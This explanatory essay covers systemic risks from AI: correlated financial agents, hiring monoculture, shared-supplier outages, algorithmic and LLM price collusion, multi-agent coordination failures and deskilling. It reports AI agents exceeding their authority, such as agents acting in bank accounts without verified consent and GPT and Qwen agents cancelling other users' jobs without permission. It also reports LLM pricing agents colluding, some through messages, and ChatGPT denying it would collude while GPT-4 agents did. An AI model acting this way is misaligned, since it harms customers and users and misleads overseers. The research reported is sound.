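Officials have begun to warn about the same mechanism. In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that traders who rely on a few models, trained on overlapping data, could respond to new information in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input might then disrupt a whole market. He added that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

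Barr was also concerned about bank deposits. A bank lends out most of the money that customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once, and a customer who expects others to withdraw has a reason to go first. Bank runs can already happen very quickly without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a day.

An agent that manages someone's savings might watch interest rates and signs of trouble at the bank, and move the money as soon as it finds a reason. Barr said this could happen faster than banks and regulators can respond. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, gives the time he had in mind as minutes. A bank needs longer than that to sell assets or borrow from the central bank. Speed would matter less if the agents acted at different times, but agents that use similar models and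 watch the same signals might all move money on the same morning.

For now, such a run looks unlikely. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Deposit insurance also gives most American households little reason to run, because it covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, whereas most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. But if customers let an agent move their money freely, their inertia no longer keeps it in place, and the agent may move even insured deposits for a slightly better interest rate. How much this matters depends on how many customers give agents this freedom and how much money they have.

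A bank also has to decide which agents to obey. Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the bank could verify. Blocking all of them would slow a bank run, but it would also stop customers with a good reason to use an agent. His proposed safeguards included proof of consent for specific actions and technical limits on what an agent can do.

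Bank of England officials have raised similar concerns about trading. In June 2026 the deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said that agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity could fall, for example, if the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell use similar models, which all rate the market too dangerous at the same moment. Many such firms withdrew during the 2010 Flash Crash.

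These warnings are arguments about what could happen, and the Federal Reserve's survey adds little evidence. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the people the Fed contacted named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but their worries included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in their shares.

### The same applicants rejected everywhere

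Shared models can do harm even when no market price or panic is involved. "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms can make worse hiring decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own recruiters rank the applicants correctly half the time and otherwise at random, independently of the other firm's recruiters. A commercial algorithm ranks the applicants correctly 70% of the time and otherwise at random, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

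| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45.0% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, slightly worse than the 45.8% they had when both used recruiters. She also becomes more likely to be left without a job. When one firm's recruiters overlook her, the other firm's may still notice her, but if both firms use the same ranking and it misses her, both overlook her.

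The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In this example, both firms gain from sharing it once it ranks the applicants correctly more than 75% of the time. So monoculture is most likely to lower the quality of hiring when the shared system is only a little better than what it replaces. (Even a very accurate system concentrates its remaining mistakes on the same people.)

When employers share a hiring system, many more applicants can end up rejected everywhere. If ten employers each reject 80% of applicants independently, about 11% of people get ten rejections. If all ten use the same system with the same settings, 80% of people get ten rejections, although the employers make just as many offers. Real employers' decisions were never fully independent, since all of them will reject a person with no qualifications for the job. But someone who interviews badly at one firm can usually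 try another, which helps little if the same model reads every application.

"Picking on the Same Person?" (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and others, uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where every system fails the same people. The paper measures this by comparing the number of people every system fails with the number expected if the systems made mistakes independently. Training separate models on the same data reliably increased homogenisation. Building them on the same large general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. The tests used standard research datasets, so they can't show how many real job seekers are affected. They suggest that two employers who start from the same LLM won't necessarily reject the same people if they adapt it differently.

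### One faulty update

A shared supplier can also fail outright. CrowdStrike is an American company whose security software runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file meant to help the software recognise a new type of attack. The file made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20, so it tried to read memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had passed the file because it was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 inputs would be there.

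CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations and some banks could not serve customers. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The damage was widespread because big organisations that many people rely on were the most likely to have bought the software, and because CrowdStrike sent the update to all of them at once. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages, so that the company can stop a faulty one before it reaches every computer.

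Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They treat a bad update to a widely used model as a common shock, and prove that adding more agents built on that model never reduces the expected loss below a certain floor. This floor corresponds to ρσ² in the variance formula, but applies to rare and severe losses. Lee also co-wrote the herding experiments.

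Agents can also influence one another. If each agent becomes more likely to do harm when others do, the effect of a fault multiplies, much as price falls did in the 1987 stock market crash. It multiplies further if agents defer to each other more under stress. Separating agents can limit how far a fault spreads between them, but it doesn't help if they all received the fault from the same source.

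Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk. They also argue that firms will spend too little on prevention, since part of the benefit goes to others. They assume that nobody can intercept or reverse an action, so their argument is weaker where someone can, such as at a bank that holds large payments for an hour. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that fitting them to data from real deployments remains an open problem.

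A faulty AI update could be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's file, which crashed computers, because a model that has become slightly harsher on loan applicants keeps running. Ren and colleagues note that suppliers update the models they host, so the version a bank tested may not be the one it is running. A faulty update could therefore lead all of a supplier's customers to make the same kind of bad decisions while their systems appear to work normally.

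### When is a shared supplier still the better choice?

Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, has also pointed to financial institutions' reliance on a few technology suppliers, EconoTimes reports. But firms have good reasons to rely on them. A large cloud company can afford spare data centres and a security team that a small bank can't.

Suppose ten banks run separate systems, each of which fails for 20 hours a year at times unrelated to the others. Together the banks lose 200 hours a year. If they all move to one supplier whose system fails for only 5 hours a year, they lose 50 hours together. But all ten banks' systems are now down at the same time for those 5 hours, which almost never happened before.

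Whether that is an improvement depends on what customers can do during a failure. Shoppers can pay with another bank's card if one bank's cards stop working. If all cards fail at once, they have to leave their shopping at the till, and the shops, their suppliers and their staff may all go unpaid. A regulator might therefore reasonably oppose a shared supplier even though each bank is right to prefer it.

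### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage was not caused by AI.

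Unrelated failures sometimes cluster. If newsworthy outages happened independently and averaged two a week, about one week in nineteen would have five or more. Nobody has a reliable count of such outages, and reporters look harder for more once a story has begun. The cluster is therefore weak evidence of a common cause. However, the companies made their statements early and have reputations to protect, and a full investigation could still find a link.

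The NSA's outage has an indirect connection with AI, though. AI systems now find many security flaws in widely used software, and organisations are hurrying to install patches to fix them. A patch changes a working system, so it can break something. The director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of patching.

More patches mean more chances of failure. If each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious fault, an organisation that installs ten in a month has about a 5% chance of at least one. If it installs 60, the chance is 26%. If staff also skip some of the testing to keep up, and the chance per patch doubles to 1%, the monthly figure rises to 45%. (These figures are invented, and real rates vary a great deal between systems.)

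When something breaks, the cause is also harder to find if many things have just changed. Staff who changed fifteen things overnight may not know which of them to undo. Knight Capital's engineers made their losses worse in 2012 by removing the wrong code. Because the flaws are in shared software, many organisations also install the same patch in the same few days, so a faulty patch can cause simultaneous failures, much as CrowdStrike's file did.

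Delaying a patch is also dangerous, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old version of the software with the new one, and AI probably makes that comparison quicker. A bank could install each patch on a few computers first and wait a week for problems to appear, but its other computers would stay open to attack during that time. AI increases the number of patches to test and may also shorten the time available to test them safely.

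## Can agents that each serve their owner leave everyone worse off?

An AI system can also harm people while doing exactly what its owner wants. If the pricing programs of rival shops all learn that high prices earn the most, the shops gain and their customers pay more. In other cases, such as when patients' agents compete for a clinic's appointments, the agents' own users can lose.

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by punishing anyone who undercuts. Managers have usually arranged this by talking to each other. In tacit collusion they never communicate, and prices stay high because each seller expects its rival to respond to a price cut with one of its own.

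### Why a seller might not undercut its rival

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each can charge a high or a low price. The table shows their daily profits.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | €1,000 each | A earns €300, B earns €1,300 |
| A charges the low price | A earns €1,300, B earns €300 | €600 each |

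If the stations competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price whatever the other did, so both would charge it and earn €600 each. But they compete every day. If A undercuts B on Monday and B responds with the low price on Tuesday and Wednesday, A has to match it and earns €2,500 over the three days. It would have earned €3,000 by keeping its price high.

The threat works only on a seller that cares enough about the future. Let δ be the value today of a euro earned tomorrow. If undercutting starts a price war that never ends, keeping the high price pays when

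1,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,300 + 600δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Software makes undercutting even less attractive because it can respond so quickly. If B matches the cut within an hour, A gains only about €12.50 before the price war begins.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover this by themselves. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table of how much each price is worth in each situation. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of last round's prices and 3,375 entries in the table. After each round, the program updates one entry:

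new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value available next round)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the prices with the highest values. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

In the main experiment, the two programs ended up with about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist could have earned compared with normal competition. That share fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

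High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round and observed the other's response. In many sessions, both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. After the cut, the rival dropped its own price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price lost money by doing so.

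Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a rival, earned little extra profit. Programs that gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35) also earned little extra, as the theory predicts.

### How much depends on the set-up?

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down. At a typical setting they took 850,000 rounds, or 97 years if prices change once an hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more modern learning method to reduce this to about 50,000 rounds, or six years at the same rate. But the programs learned to punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable in only 36% of his simulations.

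A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but much of what the program learned would apply only to its training partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the time the original training took, so that training still helped.

High prices may also come from poor learning. According to Hadfield and Koh, some researchers think that the programs experiment too little, and that forcing them to try more prices brings prices down. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed that high prices can last without any punishment. If two programs rarely experiment, they mostly charge the high price at the same time, so each keeps judging that price by what it earns when both charge it. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous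 exploration* (2023) found that letting firms choose how much their programs experiment weakens collusion but doesn't eliminate it.

Customers pay the high price either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A regulator might be able to fix poor learning by requiring more experiments, but a program that has learned to punish price cuts would need a different solution.

### Petrol stations in Germany

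The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for signs that a station had suddenly switched to automated pricing, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Most of the apparent switches happened around the time the software became widely available.

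A station might buy software because its profits were already changing, so simply comparing stations that had it with those that didn't would be misleading. The researchers therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. In a 2020 working-paper version of the study, Assad and her co-authors found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. A 28% rise on a margin of 8 cents a litre would be about 2 cents.

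This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps stations forecast demand, because a station without competitors should then benefit too. The timing also suggests learning, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and Frick estimates that the whole process takes a couple of years.

But the researchers never saw the software, and they may have misclassified some stations. The programs also might not have learned anything. A fixed rule that instantly matches every price cut would make undercutting pointless from the first day, although that wouldn't easily explain why margins took a year to rise. The study is good evidence that the software raised prices when competing stations both used it, but weaker evidence about how it did so.

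### Language models reach high prices faster

LLMs avoid the long training period because they already know a lot about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues and let them trade for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, but prices still rose well above the competitive level.

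Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. Prices were high both when agents were told not to do anything that would undermine profitability and when they were told that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. But the first instruction led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could write either instruction without considering its effect on competition.

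The agents rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, and when they did, they nearly always planned to avoid one. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A plan to undercut the rival lowered it by about as much. The agents punished each other only mildly. Even under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. An agent that undercut its rival might well have made money, so the high prices may come more from caution than from retaliation.

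In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, still much closer to the monopoly price of 1.92 than to the competitive price of 1.47.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) later varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and told some agents to care about long-run profit and others only about short-run profit.

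| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM | 10% |
| Two LLMs, one with less data on prices | 7% |
| A patient LLM and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient LLMs | 36% |
| Four patient LLMs | 11% |
| Five patient LLMs | 3% |

This suggests that collusion would often break down in real markets, where sellers differ and there may be many of them. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that four sellers can collude strongly, depending on which model they use. When all four used the same cheap Claude model, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, compared with 72% for a cheap Gemini model and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none, because they raised prices so far that they lost too many customers.

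Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than one would expect from how the other models behaved among themselves. Gemini made less profit than Claude and DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly and took some of its customers. Lee used the cheapest model from each company with reasoning at or near its minimum, so the ranking may not hold for other models. The results still show that the number of sellers is a poor guide to the risk of collusion unless one also knows which models they use.

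### Traders who hold back

Collusion can also affect financial markets. If several traders know that a share is underpriced, they earn more in total when each buys slowly, because heavy buying quickly pushes the price up to its true value. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs in a simulated market learned to hold back. The programs did so even though they had to infer each other's trades from a price that also moved for random reasons.

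Hadfield and Koh describe the cause as a bias in learning. If a program buys aggressively and loses money because other investors happened to sell at that moment, it gives aggressive buying a low rating and rarely tries it again, so the rating stays too low. If an aggressive purchase does well by luck, the program repeats it until the rating falls to a realistic level. Over time, all the programs become too cautious, and the share price reflects less of the information they hold.

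Real markets are open to traders who use other methods. Anyone who spotted the underpriced share could buy it aggressively, which would limit how long the programs could keep the profit to themselves. (This is a different problem from the correlated errors of similar models, since here the traders know the right value.)

### RealPage and shared data

RealPage sold US landlords software that recommended rents, partly using competing landlords' private lease data. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024, arguing that this let landlords coordinate rents instead of competing.

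A petrol station displays its price to everyone, but a landlord may offer one tenant a free month without competitors knowing. Private data can reveal such discounts, which makes undercutting easier to detect. Keppo and colleagues think their result for sellers with unequal data supports the theory behind the RealPage case. The match is loose because they took data away from one seller, whereas RealPage pooled data from many.

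In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in which RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old. RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor, but paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. More than two dozen property companies had separately agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims. Because the government's case against RealPage did not go to trial, it set no precedent on how far landlords may rely on shared software.

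### Why competition law has trouble with tacit collusion

The Justice Department could point to contracts and to data that landlords gave RealPage. Two petrol stations with separate pricing programs leave no such evidence. US law on price-fixing requires an agreement, and EU law requires an agreement or another form of concerted action. A firm may generally watch a rival's public price and respond to it. A ban on such responses would be hard to write, because firms also compete by cutting prices when their rivals do.

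Courts could reasonably be lenient about tacit collusion while it seemed difficult for people to achieve. Calvano and colleagues argue that software weakens this assumption but also lets regulators run a test they could not run on a manager. They can demand a copy of a firm's program, put it in a simulated market, and see whether it retaliates when a rival's price is cut. The test would work best on a program that stays the same, and an LLM's behaviour may change when someone edits a sentence in its instructions or its supplier updates it.

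Asking a model whether it would collude is no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had done something very similar in their experiment. Evidence is mixed on whether forbidding collusion works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but Lee cites an experiment in which a written ban failed and only outside enforcement reduced it.

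US officials have begun to say that firms are responsible for what their AI models do. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But it is unclear which firm should be liable. In Lee's markets, the seller that raised prices most was not the one that profited most.

Explicit agreements between agents would be easier to prosecute. In a version of Vending-Bench where agents could write to each other, some colluded through messages, and such messages would leave a written record.

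### When the agents' own users lose

Owners of pricing programs at least gain from high prices. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, the people who lost were the agents' own users. The study compared a team in which each person had a separate agent with a single agent that served everybody. It covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, where people shared something that could not satisfy all of them:

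- Researchers shared a limited overnight budget for AI use.
- Programmers had to get fixes approved before a software release.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking.

The table gives results for two Claude models, with agents that could message each other. For the budget and the release, the scores are shares of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to make way.

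| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as a team did.

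With the AI budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a group can do well overall even when some of its members are treated badly.

For group orders, the request nearly always reached the inbox of the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet read it. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not send messages (81%) than when they could (70%).

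Simple fixes helped a lot. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders, 73% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the rule. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. This comparison favors the team because the single agent's score came from runs without the new instructions, but it still suggests that much of the original gap came from poor procedures, which an employer could fix.

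The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the results can't show how often such conflicts arise in real offices. They also used AI models to judge whether agents had acted without consent, and didn't check those judgments against people's. Nor did they compare the agents with human assistants, who also leave messages unread.

Having a single agent for everyone wouldn't always work either. Patients at one clinic could probably share one, but people in a dispute might not trust an agent that also works for the other side. And if all the petrol stations in a town let one agent choose their prices, it could set them as high as a monopolist would.

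## What does handing tasks to AI do to skills, jobs and responsibility at work?

AI can also weaken an organisation by doing one task well. Suppose an insurer gives an AI system its simplest claims, such as those for cracked phone screens, which junior staff used to settle. The system is faster than they were and makes fewer mistakes, but a test of its accuracy on these claims would not reveal the problems it causes elsewhere in the organisation. The remaining staff now settle few claims by hand, so they will be slow if the system fails. Beginners no longer get the easy claims that taught them to judge hard ones. Every claim the system can't settle goes to a few senior people, whose queue grows. When the system wrongly refuses a batch of claims, the claims manager and the IT department each think the other was checking it.

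### Do doctors get worse at what AI does for them?

Deskilling is the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the task. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

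Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible polyps in late 2021. From then on, the clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4%. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the markings search less attentively without them.

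Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

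Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they began using it. The later patients could simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors' own skill had declined, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skill had declined in this way. The study included no clinics that never introduced AI, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

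The result also depends heavily on a few people. The five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. People with unusually high scores in one period tend to score lower in the next anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, objected to calling the change deskilling. They argued that doctors who leave spotting growths to AI may put more effort into examining the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it will need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommended regular practice without AI and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant the study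 only to generate hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis differently. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

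| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may be less alert without it, then recover once they stop using it permanently.

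But the Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. An average of about 17 months passed between the inexperienced doctors' first and last phases, and the practice they got in that time could have hidden some deskilling. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is still within the margin of error.

Smaller studies tend to be reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection stayed steady after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early sign that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect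 is. So it is plausible that doctors become less attentive on days without AI, but there is little evidence that they lose the skill permanently.

Whether a hospital should worry depends on how often its doctors will have to work without AI. Suppose they find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, and afterwards in 34% with it and 22% without it. The hospital will find adenomas in more patients than before if the AI is available for more than half of the examinations. An AI that fails one day a year would easily meet that condition.

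All these studies measured individual doctors at a few clinics. The loss of skill would become a problem for a whole health service if many hospitals used the same AI supplier and its software failed, as CrowdStrike's security software did in 2024. Normally a hospital in trouble can send urgent patients to another, but doctors at all the affected hospitals would be working without the AI, and out of practice, at the same time. Nobody has studied such a failure.

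### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Beginners do not yet have the kind of skill that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose. They usually acquire it by doing the simple parts of a job for pay, and these are often the parts that AI does best.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for the effect in records from ADP, an American payroll company, which cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work an LLM could do or help with. Software development and customer service ranked high.

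Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. It rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have 89, which is 19% fewer. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a different method, so they can't be compared with the 19%.)

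Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew. Young workers' employment has fallen mostly because firms have hired fewer of them, and firms have not dismissed more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use AI more as an assistant, employment of young workers has held steady or grown.

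Other events could explain some of this. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and higher borrowing costs give firms a reason to hire less. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so part of the later fall could be a return to normal. The timing gives these explanations some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, and cite similar findings by Frank and others and by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet.

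To test such explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between the occupations. The table shows the gaps in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points.

| Adjusted for | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
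| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring doesn't explain it well either, because by November 2022 the exposed occupations had already fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic level relative to others, and they have since dropped well below it. The pattern also remains after excluding technology firms and computer jobs.

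Education is the more serious alternative explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Perhaps the job market for young graduates has got worse for reasons unrelated to AI. But LLMs are strongest at written knowledge, which is also what universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. There is a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to graduates. With all three adjustments, the data are consistent with anything from a 19-point disadvantage for exposed occupations to a slight advantage.

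ADP's sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the American economy does, and national surveys show a smaller divergence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the pattern without claiming to prove that AI caused it. AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but nobody can yet say how much.

### Who will train the next experts?

If firms hire fewer beginners, a profession could end up short of experts, even if each firm makes a sensible choice. A firm that trains a beginner pays for her mistakes and for the time colleagues spend correcting them, and a rival may hire her once she is good. Until now, the routine work she did while learning helped make up for these costs. If AI does that work more cheaply, each firm has a reason to hire only experienced people and leave the training to others.

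A shortage of experienced workers would appear slowly. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experienced members who each work for 25 years, so that 40 retire every year and 40 new people replace them. If firms then train only 32 a year, the profession is short of 8 people after the first year, which nobody will notice, and 80 after ten. Training replacements would then take years, and there would be fewer experienced people to teach them. Much of what those people know is not written down.

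This would matter less if AI could soon do the experts' work as well, or if it helped beginners learn faster. The Norwegian trial gives only weak support for faster learning, since beginners found more polyps while using the AI but showed no clear gain once they stopped using it.

### Where does the work pile up?

If AI speeds up one stage of a process, more work arrives at the next, as scientists are already reporting. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. Many also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) puts the share at nearly half.

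Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests all of them. If AI doubles the number of ideas but raises the number of tests only to 12, the backlog of untested ideas grows by eight a month and reaches 96 after a year. Tests are harder to speed up because cells take days to grow and patients take months to recover. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI isn't helping scientists as much in the laboratory.

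A laboratory can be better off even if its queue grows. The one in the example now tests 12 ideas a month instead of ten, and it can choose the best 12 out of 20. The queue does harm if the scientists can't tell which ideas are good, or if they skip checks to get through it. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they save, and it can't show that AI caused the backlogs.

How much people check AI output is hard to measure. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something. They may have checked the rest in other ways, or it may not have needed checking.

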